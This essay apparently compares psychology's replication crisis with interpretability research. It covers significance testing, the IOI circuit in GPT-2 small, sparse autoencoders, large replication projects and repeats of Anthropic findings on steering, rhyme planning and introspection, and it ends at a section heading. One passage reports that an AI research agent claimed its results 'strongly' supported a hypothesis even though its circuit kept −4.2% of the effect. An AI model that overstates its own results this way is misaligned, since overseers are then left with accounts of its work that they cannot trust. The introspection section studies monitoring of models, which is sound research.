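# Psychology's replication crisis and its lessons for interpretability research

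## How psychology and interpretability turn observations into findings

In the years after 2011, psychologists learned that many published results in their field did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. This became known as the replication crisis. In the best-known attempt, a team led by the psychologist Brian Nosek repeated 100 studies, and only 36% of the originally significant results were significant again. Psychologists mostly blame small samples, analyses flexible enough to produce a significant result from almost any data, and the habit of publishing positive results and leaving the rest unpublished.

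Interpretability research is younger than psychology and has an odder subject. A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program performs well. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so developers can build a working network without knowing how it works. Interpretability researchers look inside the network and try to explain how it works, but they have few shared rules for deciding when they have succeeded. Whether psychology's experience can help them depends on how each field gets from an observation to a published claim, which is easiest to see by following one ordinary study in each.

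### A psychology experiment

In an invented experiment on noise and memory, a psychologist recruits 80 people and gives them the same list of 30 words to learn. Forty of them, picked at random, study the list in a quiet room, while the other forty study it with a recording of a busy café playing. Ten minutes later, everyone writes down as many words as they can remember. The quiet group averages 16 words and the café group 14. The standard deviation within each group (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the group's average) is 4 words.

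The café noise may not be why people recalled two fewer words, since any two groups of 40 people will differ a little. The psychologist therefore starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that noise has no effect on recall. She then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as hers if that assumption were true. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03. This means that if noise had no effect, roughly three in a hundred experiments like this one would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other. By convention, psychologists call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this result qualifies.

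When there is no effect, one test in twenty still passes under this convention, and the psychologist reports a false positive. The probability that the null hypothesis is true depends partly on how plausible the effect was before the test, which the p-value does not include. A p of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, though people often read it that way.

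The p-value also doesn't measure how large the effect is. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation. Here d is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so the averages differ by half a standard deviation. Another measure, the correlation r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If the setting (café or quiet) is one quantity and the number of words recalled is the other, the same result gives an r with an absolute value of about 0.24.

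Whether a result is statistically significant depends on the sample size as well as the effect size. With 20 people in each group and the same averages and spread, d would still be 0.5, but p would be about 0.12, which is not significant. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. If the true d is 0.5, a study with 40 people in each group has a power of about 60%, so about four in ten such studies would miss the effect.

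The psychologist has a p-value of 0.03, so she writes the paper. She found that 40 people recalled two words fewer than another 40, and in the title this becomes "background noise impairs memory". Her reviewers accept that step because the p-value is below 0.05. This is a crude justification, and much of the crisis came from researchers getting below 0.05 when there was no effect to find. But every author, reviewer and editor in the field knew what the threshold was.

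### An interpretability study

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model does it. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but the task is still a standard test bed, and *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) both use it to try out ways of intervening on a model.

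GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word's position to another. The numbers it computes while processing an input are its activations. At the end, it gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues used the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one as their outcome measure. They generated 100,000 sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

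The behaviour is hardly in doubt, even without a significance test, but its explanation still needs to be established. Wang and colleagues proposed a simple procedure: find the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The tools available for testing whether GPT-2 small does anything like this support claims of very different strength.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. For IOI, one might collect the activations at the second "John" in a few thousand sentences and train a probe to tell whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai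 and colleagues, 2025) classes what probes detect as correlations. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) in effect built a probe for failure. They used 768 activations from partway through the model to predict which of 300 IOI sentences it would get wrong. Their score of 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, shows that the activations predict failure well, but it does not yet explain why the model fails.

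To make such numbers readable, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites activations as a few active items, called features, from a large dictionary. They then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on 2,000 IOI sentences and found, for each of 16 names, a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much weaker when it was the name to avoid. One of them looks very much like a feature for "the answer is Mary". Researchers have to rely mostly on this kind of resemblance at this stage because, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, nobody has a list of the true features to check the dictionary against.

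A strong statistical association can suggest the wrong explanation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also searched 24,576 SAE features for ones associated with failure, using statistical measures common in psychology. Their top feature had a Cohen's d of 2.93, nearly six times the invented café effect, and a p-value below 0.0000000001 even after a correction for testing so many features. Its automatically generated label concerned cryptographic keys. It was active almost only on sentences in which somebody hands over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. One possible explanation is that the word triggers associations with encryption, which interfere with the grammar. If so, removing the feature should have improved accuracy, but when Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted it from the model's activations and reran the 45 sentences, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

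Their deletion was an ablation, which removes an activation to see how the output changes. Patching replaces the activation with one from another input for the same purpose. Both are experiments, because the researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. In an ablation, the researcher must choose what value to put in place of the removed activation. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they used a head's average activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in this place but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

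Munigety patched one attention head at a time between pairs of sentences that differ only in their names. Patching head 9 in layer 9 alone closed the whole gap between the model's runs on the two sentences. The name features had a weaker effect. Ablating one lowered the logit difference for its own name by 0.67 on average and hardly affected other names, but the model still got 98% of sentences right with fifteen ablated at once. This suggests that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

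SAE features may be most useful as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads pass on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but they could not say what form it took. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the features involved and guessed that the signal marks whether the name came before or after the word "and". They tested this guess by patching, without using an SAE. They first patched in activations from sentences that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of the "and", which preserved 93% of the logit difference. When they instead used sentences that changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

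Researchers can also steer a model instead of removing something from it. Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Makelov and colleagues did something close to this on IOI: they subtracted the features for one name or position, added those for another, and checked whether the model then answered as if the sentence had changed. SAE features gave them less control than a dictionary they had built from the known names and positions in each sentence.

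The largest claim in this family is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced theirs backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct route to the final scores, kept the heads with a large effect, then looked for the heads that influence those, repeating this step towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads register that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0) attend less to John, so they copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which they had not expected. When they knocked out all the name movers, these heads took over and the logit difference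 dropped by only 5%, so a researcher relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Faithfulness measures how well a proposed circuit or explanation matches what the network does. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to respond alike when the same heads are removed. The two responded alike when the heads were chosen at random, but when a search picked heads to make the two differ, their logit differences diverged by as much as 3.09, almost as much as the whole model's original 3.56.

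They also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model works by detecting duplicate names, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John. They concede that someone could have thought of this prediction without the circuit. They claimed that these 26 heads do most of the task by the simple procedure above, and they listed the gaps in this explanation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) later used a different method and found SAE features whose roles match those of several classes of heads.

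### The two studies side by side

| | Noise and memory | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 80 people, no two alike | One trained network, run on any number of sentences |
| What researchers can observe | The words each person writes down | Every activation on every input |
| What they can intervene on | The room and the word list | Any activation, alone or in combination |
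| Cost of a repeat | 80 new people and some weeks | Minutes of computing |
| Threshold for a claim | p below 0.05 | None that the field has agreed on |

Interpretability researchers have far more access to what they study than psychologists do. Sharkey and colleagues describe the degree of control over AI systems as "simply not possible in biological systems", and the IOI work supports this. No psychologist can have a person read the same sentence twice and delete one intermediate step of their thinking the second time. Interpretability researchers can also repeat some experiments quickly and cheaply. Munigety ran every experiment in the paper in about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor, and among other things found Wang and colleagues' three name movers again. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's main analysis took about as long on a laptop. Larger models need more expensive hardware, though, and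 working out a circuit by hand is slow for any model. Full access to a model's activations also doesn't guarantee that researchers understand them. Munigety's fifteen name features account for only 31% of the variation in the activations they come from.

Psychology is ahead in the last row of the table. Faithfulness is the closest thing interpretability has to a common measure, but researchers have not agreed on a minimum score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) treats anything below 85% as too poor a match to count as a circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which builds circuits out of SAE features, reports values from 7% to 348% and describes 20% as on par with earlier published work. The choice of minimum determines what the circuit is. In one of the models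 in the 2026 paper, reaching 70% on IOI took 512 connections, and reaching 95% took 16,000. Even the 87% for the original IOI circuit depends partly on how faithfulness is measured. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders ablated connections instead of whole heads in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), the typical score rose well above 100%.

Head 10.7 is a small example of what can happen without a shared test. Wang and colleagues found that it pushes the right answer down and called it a negative name mover. Munigety measured an effect in the same direction but calls it a backup head. *ObserverBench* lists it as a negative name mover but says these heads suppress the competing name, which would push the right answer up. The measurement has replicated well, but descriptions of what the head does now conflict, and authors and reviewers had no agreed procedure that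 would have caught this.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for common guidelines and says that the field still lacks any standardized system for auditing its experiments. Psychologists had a shared test for their claims, although it turned out to be far too easy to pass. Interpretability researchers have not yet settled on any test, even though they can see and change everything inside the models they study, while psychologists could see very little of what went on inside their subjects.

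## Replication: what it tests and what attempts have found

Other researchers can check a published result in three ways. In a reproduction, they run the same analysis on the same data to see whether they get the same numbers. To test robustness, they analyse the same data, or the same model, in other defensible ways to see whether the conclusion holds. In a replication, they test the same claim on new data. A finding can pass one check and fail another, so it matters which one people mean when they say a result "held up". Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and psychology's best-known replication project has "reproducibility" in its title.

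### The same result checked three ways

Suppose a colleague wants to check the invented café experiment. To reproduce it, he reruns the psychologist's analysis script on the original spreadsheet and checks that the p-value is 0.03. To test its robustness, he might leave out anyone who recalled fewer than five words, or compare the groups with a different statistical test. To replicate it, he has to recruit 80 new people and run the experiment again.

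Social scientists now have a large study of each check, all from a programme called SCORE, which involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and Daley, 2026) tested reproducibility. Most findings could be reproduced when the original researchers had shared their data and code, but when they hadn't, it often remained unclear whether the findings were reproducible (WesternU, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, 2026). To test robustness, at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 claims (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). The replication study is discussed below.

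The same three checks apply to the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Rerunning Wang and colleagues' code on GPT-2 small with their sentences should give the same faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues tested robustness by ablating connections instead of whole heads, and the score changed a great deal. A replication would need new sentences, ideally from templates that Wang and colleagues did not write.

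Reproduction should be nearly automatic in interpretability, because a trained network computes practically the same activations whenever it gets the same input. Even a replication is a weak test if the new sentences come from the old templates. Wang and colleagues used so many sentences that another set of the same kind will give almost the same average. A psychologist who tests 80 new people runs a real risk of contradicting the original claim, but interpretability researchers run a comparable risk only when they change the kind of sentence or the model.

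### How psychologists came to doubt their results

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell, published *Feeling the Future* in one of the field's leading journals. The paper reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, which seemed to show that people can sense events that have not happened yet. In one experiment, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, participants guessed right 53.1% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, participants took a memory test on a list of words and then practised some of those words. They did better on the test at recalling the words they later practised than the words they did not.

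Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, and Bem had used psychology's standard methods. Psychologists who did not believe in precognition therefore had to ask how those methods could produce so much evidence for it.

Ritchie, Wiseman and French repeated the last of the word experiments three times, with 50 people each time as in the original, and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem declined to consider their paper because it did not publish direct replications, so they published it elsewhere as *Failing the Future* (2012). Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues ran seven experiments on 3,289 people for *Correcting the Past* (2012) and found an average Cohen's d of 0.04, against about 0.2 in Bem's experiments. Bem and three colleagues responded in 2015 with a meta-analysis of 90 experiments, which found a small but highly significant effect. But combining experiments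 doesn't help much if the people who ran them could all have been biased in the same direction. Kekecs and colleagues (2023) later repeated the curtain experiment in ten laboratories, under a plan that believers and sceptics had agreed on beforehand. Their participants were right in 49.89% of almost 38,000 guesses.

Many more psychologists had built their work on ego depletion than on precognition. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the classic experiment, by Baumeister and colleagues (1998), hungry students sat in front of fresh cookies and a bowl of radishes. Those allowed only the radishes gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten the cookies lasted about 19. By 2010, Hagger and colleagues could combine 198 published tests, which had an average effect size of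 d = 0.62.

Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, published in 2016, which found a d of 0.04. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that the task, a computer exercise with letters, did not use up much self-control. Vohs later led a second project with other tasks, in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found a d of 0.06. Dang and colleagues (2021) did find an effect of about 0.1 in 12 laboratories. The effect may exist, but it is far smaller than the 198 published tests suggested.

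In 2011 it also emerged that Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, had been inventing data for years. Investigators eventually established fraud in 55 of his publications. The case added to the sense of crisis, but nobody has shown that fraud explains more than a small part of the failed replications. Bem, Baumeister and the many researchers who had confirmed ego depletion tested real people, unlike Stapel. Any lesson for interpretability researchers therefore concerns how honest people can mislead themselves with ordinary methods.

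### The Open Science Collaboration and its critics

To find out how common failures like Bem and ego depletion were, Nosek's team of 270 researchers, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. They used the original materials when available, asked the original researchers to comment on their plans, and chose samples large enough for an average statistical power of 92%.

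Almost all (97%) of the original results had been significant. If all of these effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 (36%) were. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell by half, from 0.40 to 0.20. In cognitive psychology, 50% of results replicated, compared with 25% in social psychology. Results with lower original p-values also replicated more often, at 63% for those with a p below 0.001 and only 18% for those just under the 0.05 threshold.

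Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) published a critique in *Science*, where the project's results had also appeared. They argued in part from chance: the Open Science Collaboration had repeated each study only once, and single repeats often fail even when the effect is real. An earlier project, Many Labs, had repeated its studies in about 35 laboratories each and pooled the data, with a success rate of 85%. Gilbert and colleagues calculated that this rate would have been only 34% if Many Labs had relied on single repeats.

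Gilbert and colleagues also argued that many of the replications were not faithful to the original studies. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The success rate was about 60% when the original researchers had endorsed the plan for repeating their study and 15% when they had not. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with psychology being in good shape.

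In a reply, Anderson and colleagues (2016), who had worked on the project, disputed the statistics and said that the data could support an optimistic or a pessimistic reading but did not yet justify either. They also reasonably argued that researchers who suspect their effect is fragile may be less willing to endorse a plan to replicate it, so the gap in success rates between endorsed and unendorsed replications does not show that poor plans caused the failures.

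Ebersole and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Many Labs 5*. They took ten of the studies whose original researchers had reservations about the replication plans, revised the plans with expert reviewers, and ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories each. If poor plans had caused the failures, the revised versions should have produced stronger effects. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

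Any two studies differ in their participants, setting and year, so a defender of the original can always say that one of these differences mattered, and sometimes it did. But *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings in samples from 36 countries and territories, and about half failed. Those that failed overall tended to fail nearly everywhere, which is hard to explain if they depend on finding the right population. To save a result this way, a defender has to name the difference and show that the effect returns under the original condition. Vohs tried this for ego depletion without success.

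### The picture in 2026

The largest project so far is Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the replication part of SCORE. It covers 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals in psychology, economics, education and other fields. The starting sample was random, but whether a replication went ahead also depended on cost and whether a suitable team was available. Every claim was a positive result. Other researchers reviewed the replication plans in advance, and the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%.

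Of the 274 claims, 55.1% were significant again in the same direction. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts once, the rate is 49.3%. For the 58 psychology papers, it is 49.0%. That is higher than the Open Science Collaboration's 36%, but the difference doesn't establish that replicability has improved, because the two projects sampled different journals and years, and Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year of publication. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical replicated effect accounts for less than a fifth of the variation that the original seemed to.

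Some of this decline would happen even in a healthy field. If researchers repeat only positive results, they will repeat more studies that overestimated their effect than studies that underestimated it, so the repeats will find smaller effects on average. But almost 90% of the claims that such papers test are already significant, so selecting only the positive ones changes the sample little and cannot easily account for a fall of more than half.

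The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate is for replications whose margin of error includes the original effect. This test is strict because a real effect can count as a failure if it is smaller or larger than the original. The highest rate is for pairs of studies whose combined effect differs from zero. This test is lenient because half of the evidence is the original study, already known to be positive. The median rate is 49.3%, the same as the rate from simply counting significant results.

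López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that none of the 13 measures can reliably determine whether a replication succeeded from one original study and one replication of the size typical in this project. This supports part of what Gilbert and colleagues had said about single repeats, but not their optimism, because uncertainty about each pair averages out over many pairs. When López-Nicolás combined each original with its replication and corrected for likely bias in the original, the estimates were much closer to those of the replications. The combined evidence still pointed to a real effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. Many of the original claims were probably right that an effect existed but badly wrong about its size.

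A single failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a finding, and Tyner and colleagues add that a single success is only weak evidence in its favor. The original study and the replication may share a flaw that reproduces the effect even though the explanation is wrong. The researchers write that the problem to solve "is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". The warning about shared flaws may be the more important one for interpretability, as the conflicting descriptions of head 10.7 suggest.

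### What reruns of interpretability research have found

Interpretability does not seem to have a counterpart to these projects. Nobody has retested a random sample of its published findings and reported how many held up. A smaller step came in 2026, when BlackboxNLP, a workshop series on interpreting language models, invited researchers to test published results against stronger baselines and on other models. In machine learning as a whole, 1,221 people using coding agents spent 19 days examining 2,226 papers from ICML, a major conference. According to Plushcap's *what we learned by reproducing 2200 papers from icml*, a summary of a post by the company Hugging Face, they fully reproduced 266 papers and disputed at least one claim in 23%, though some of their objections turned out to be wrong.

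*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a success rate for interpretability. It presents MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read a piece of research, run its code and fill in a checklist. The checklist covers coherence (whether the conclusions match the results and the plan), reproducibility, and generalizability, for which an agent looks for at least one new model or input on which the finding holds.

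They applied it to 30 research outputs, ten written by people and twenty produced by an AI research agent. Ten of the agent's outputs were attempts to redo known work, such as the IOI circuit, and the other ten investigated open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. Of the 30 outputs, 93% failed at least one reproducibility check, 80% failed at least one coherence check, and 10% failed at least one generalizability check.

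The first of these numbers sounds far worse than anything in psychology, but it measures something else. A project fails if it misses any one of 11 reproducibility requirements in any one of three evaluation runs, and the requirements differ a great deal in importance:

| Requirement | Projects that failed it |
|---|---|
| The code runs without errors | 73% |
| The code correctly does what the description says | 67% |
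| No piece of code needlessly repeats another | 63% |
| Every piece of code serves the project's goal | 37% |
| The rerun gives numbers within 5% of the original | 37% |
| The rerun leads to the same conclusions | 3% |

Repetitive code doesn't make a result wrong, and human experts who used the same checklist mostly disagreed with the agents about it. When code failed to run, the cause was often a missing software package or a mistake that the research agent corrected a few steps later. Incorrect code is more serious, but only one project in 30 failed on the last row, which comes closest to what people usually want to know.

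In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the rerun changed a number but not the conclusion. The research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's, and the rerun gave 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while Bai and colleagues' agent used all of them. The human-written projects had problems too. One, on erasing concepts from a model, came without the code for two of the experiments in its paper, so nobody could have reproduced them from the materials provided.

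A rerun that leads to the same conclusion is weak evidence that the conclusion is true. The agent that redid the IOI work said its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Rerunning the agent's code would give the same −4.2%. MechEvalAgent's coherence check flagged the mismatch between the claim and the result. The most common coherence failure, found in 80% of projects, was reporting no error bars, significance tests or other measure of uncertainty. All twenty projects by the AI agent had this problem, as did four of the ten by people.

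The 10% for generalizability may be too favorable. A finding passes if it holds in a single new case, and some of the agents' checks were shallow, such as whether early layers play roughly the same role in another model. All three failures were in human-written projects, partly because people's code is often tailored to one type of network. Bai and colleagues chose the ten human-written projects themselves rather than at random, so none of these percentages can be applied to the published literature. The results still show that code that should give the same answer every time often fails to run for someone else.

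### Repeats on other models

In a prominent 2024 paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet and reported interpretable features that they could use to steer the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt looked for the same results in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that anyone can download, using SAEs that others had already trained on it.

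The replicators reproduced the basic results. They found a feature in layer 18 that was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When they turned the coffee feature up, it continued with coffee.

They then looked at other features, and many behaved less well. One labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", so it also responded to "coffin". When they turned it down, the model wrote about a funeral using "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all words and word fragments. Steering was also sensitive to strength. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength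 of 2.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they present examples and lacked the resources for a representative sample. Examples may be enough to judge a safety tool, since a few easily found failures are a reason not to rely on it. But hand-picked features, whether good or bad, can't show how common good features are, so the paper shares this weakness with the work it criticizes. Its SAEs were also much smaller, with about 32,000 features per layer compared with up to 34 million for Claude, and another AI model had written the labels. Some of the failures may therefore come from these SAEs and labels rather than from Llama or the general method.

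*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) examined a claim by Anthropic researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Their evidence came from giving the model a line ending in "grab it". They found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these features and injected one for another word, the rhyme changed only if they did so at the line break.

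Jacopin split this into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the plan is already present there. The tests used four open models that Jacopin estimates are hundreds of times smaller than Claude. The first claim held up in all seven combinations of model, feature dictionary and rhyme, but the other two did not. The effective position was right before the rhyme, where injecting a word comes close to directly setting the model's next word. Injecting a word at the line break also had a strong effect, but on the wrong word. In one model, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change.

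Feature dictionaries can miss things, so Jacopin also patched one of the models without using them, replacing all its activations at the line break with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference well within chance. An earlier paper by Jacopin had described the single effective position as a replication of Anthropic's result. Its graph had the same shape as the original, with one tall bar and the rest flat, but the tall bar was in a different place and probably had a different cause.

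The highest-stakes claim concerns introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told models that the experimenters might insert a "thought" into their activations. He then added a vector representing a concept to those activations and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. If models can report on their internal states even some of the time, developers might one day use these reports to monitor them.

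An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, with two of Lindsey's concepts and five steering strengths. An answer counted only if the model immediately said that it noticed something and named the right concept, in coherent text. None of the 400 trials with an injected concept met these criteria. The model wrote coherently under weak steering but didn't mention the concept, which came up only under strong steering, in text that was otherwise nonsense.

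Llama had 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt, enough for its zero successes to be somewhat informative. If its success rate had matched Claude's 20% in even one combination, the chance of 20 misses in a row there would have been about 1%. Llama probably doesn't do this as well as Claude did, at least for these two concepts and in the version the researcher could afford to run, which stored the model's numbers at reduced precision.

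Studies of other open models have found more positive results under looser criteria. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs of detection in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It measured the probabilities of possible answers, which can shift even when the model still answers no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists further replications in open models, including one by Lederman and Mahowald, who ask whether a steered model merely registers that the text before it has become improbable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes a control in which a model reads a transcript of the experiment and says whether the model in the transcript received a thought. It concludes that detection does not depend on the content of the thought. A model that notices a disturbance without knowing what it is about would pass the looser tests and fail the strict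 one, so the null result and the positive ones can both be right.

### Whether a different model is a replication

None of these repeats used the model in the original study. Tyner and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. If an American study from 2009 used President Obama as an example of a sitting leader, someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about. They write that calling a new study a replication is "a theoretical commitment" that it tests the same claim.

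"Background noise impairs memory" is a claim about people, so 80 new people are a fair test of it. Interpretability claims vary much more in scope. Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, and no finding in Llama could refute that. The Anthropic team wrote that SAEs produce interpretable features for "large models", which covers Llama, so Ronge and colleagues' study was a replication, and it succeeded on the basic point. Lindsey's finding that some models can sometimes detect an injected thought is true if even one model can do so. The null result on Llama therefore counts only against the broader idea that any large model with similar training would do the same.

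Researchers replicating a circuit also need to decide when two models contain the same one. No component has an exact counterpart in another model; head 9.9, for example, exists only in GPT-2 small. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests that components correspond if they do the same job, and that the match is more convincing if they also emerge in similar ways during training. It tested this idea on a simple kind of attention head, in networks that differed only in size or random starting point. Similar networks are a good place to start because a failure there would be hard to attribute to differences between the models. When a finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku fails to replicate in a model hundreds of times smaller, almost any difference between the two could be responsible. Jacopin therefore treats the result as a possible limit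 on where rhyme planning occurs, not as a refutation, and notes that other researchers have found stronger signs of planning in larger open models.

This is the appeal to hidden differences again, and here it is more plausible than it was in psychology. Two groups of students have more in common than Claude and Llama, which different companies trained on different data for partly different purposes. The appeal should also be easier to test here, because a sceptic can rerun an experiment on an exact copy of the original model if that model is open. But all three of these findings are about Claude, whose activations only Anthropic can inspect. If Anthropic ran the Llama experiment's code on Claude Opus 4.1 and found the 20% again, the explanation for the null result would lie in Llama. If Anthropic found nothing, the fault would lie in the code or in the original finding. Outsiders can't run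 this test, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

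## Flexible analysis: how choices along the way change the result

Eight of Bem's nine experiments on precognition gave significant results. If nobody can sense the future and each experiment had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least eight significant results was about one in three billion. So either precognition is real or the true chance of a false positive was far higher than 5%. Psychologists who drew the second conclusion began to examine the decisions researchers make between collecting data and reporting a p-value.

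### One experiment, several ways to go wrong

The psychologist in the invented café experiment compared the average recall of two groups and got a p-value of 0.03. With the same 80 people, she could have left out anyone who recalled fewer than five words, accepted misspelled words, adjusted for age, or scored only the first or second half of the list. These four decisions allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 analyses, and a sensible psychologist could defend any of them.

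Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. They reviewed how about 30 articles in a leading journal treated reaction times. Some researchers discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds as too fast to be genuine, while others set the cutoff at 300. The cutoff for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds.

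If the psychologist runs several of her 24 analyses and reports one that reached significance, she is p-hacking. She may do this in good faith, because it is easy to believe that the analysis that gave a significant result was the right one all along. The term "p-hacking" also comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, according to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critique of their article.

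She can also go wrong with a single analysis. Suppose she notices that two people in the quiet group recalled only three words each. She decides they weren't trying and leaves them out. This is reasonable, but if the same two people had been in the café group, she might have blamed the noise for their scores and kept them. Gelman and Loken (2013) named this problem in *The garden of forking paths*. The researcher runs only one analysis, but her choice of analysis depends on the data.

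Or suppose noise makes no difference to recall of the whole list, but the café group does much worse on the second half. She remembers a theory that noise disrupts recent memories, and she writes her introduction as if she had set out to test it. This is HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), a term the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced in *HARKing* (1998) for presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come first.

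Psychologists disagree about how much harm HARKing does. Mark Rubin argues in *The Costs of HARKing* that critics have blamed it for problems with other causes, and that nobody has yet shown that it lowered replication rates. He has a point, since a p-value does not depend on when somebody thought of the theory. HARKing does harm mainly by hiding how much the psychologist searched the data. Readers who believe that she predicted a result for the second half of the list will not ask how many other parts of the data she looked at first.

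### How false positives add up

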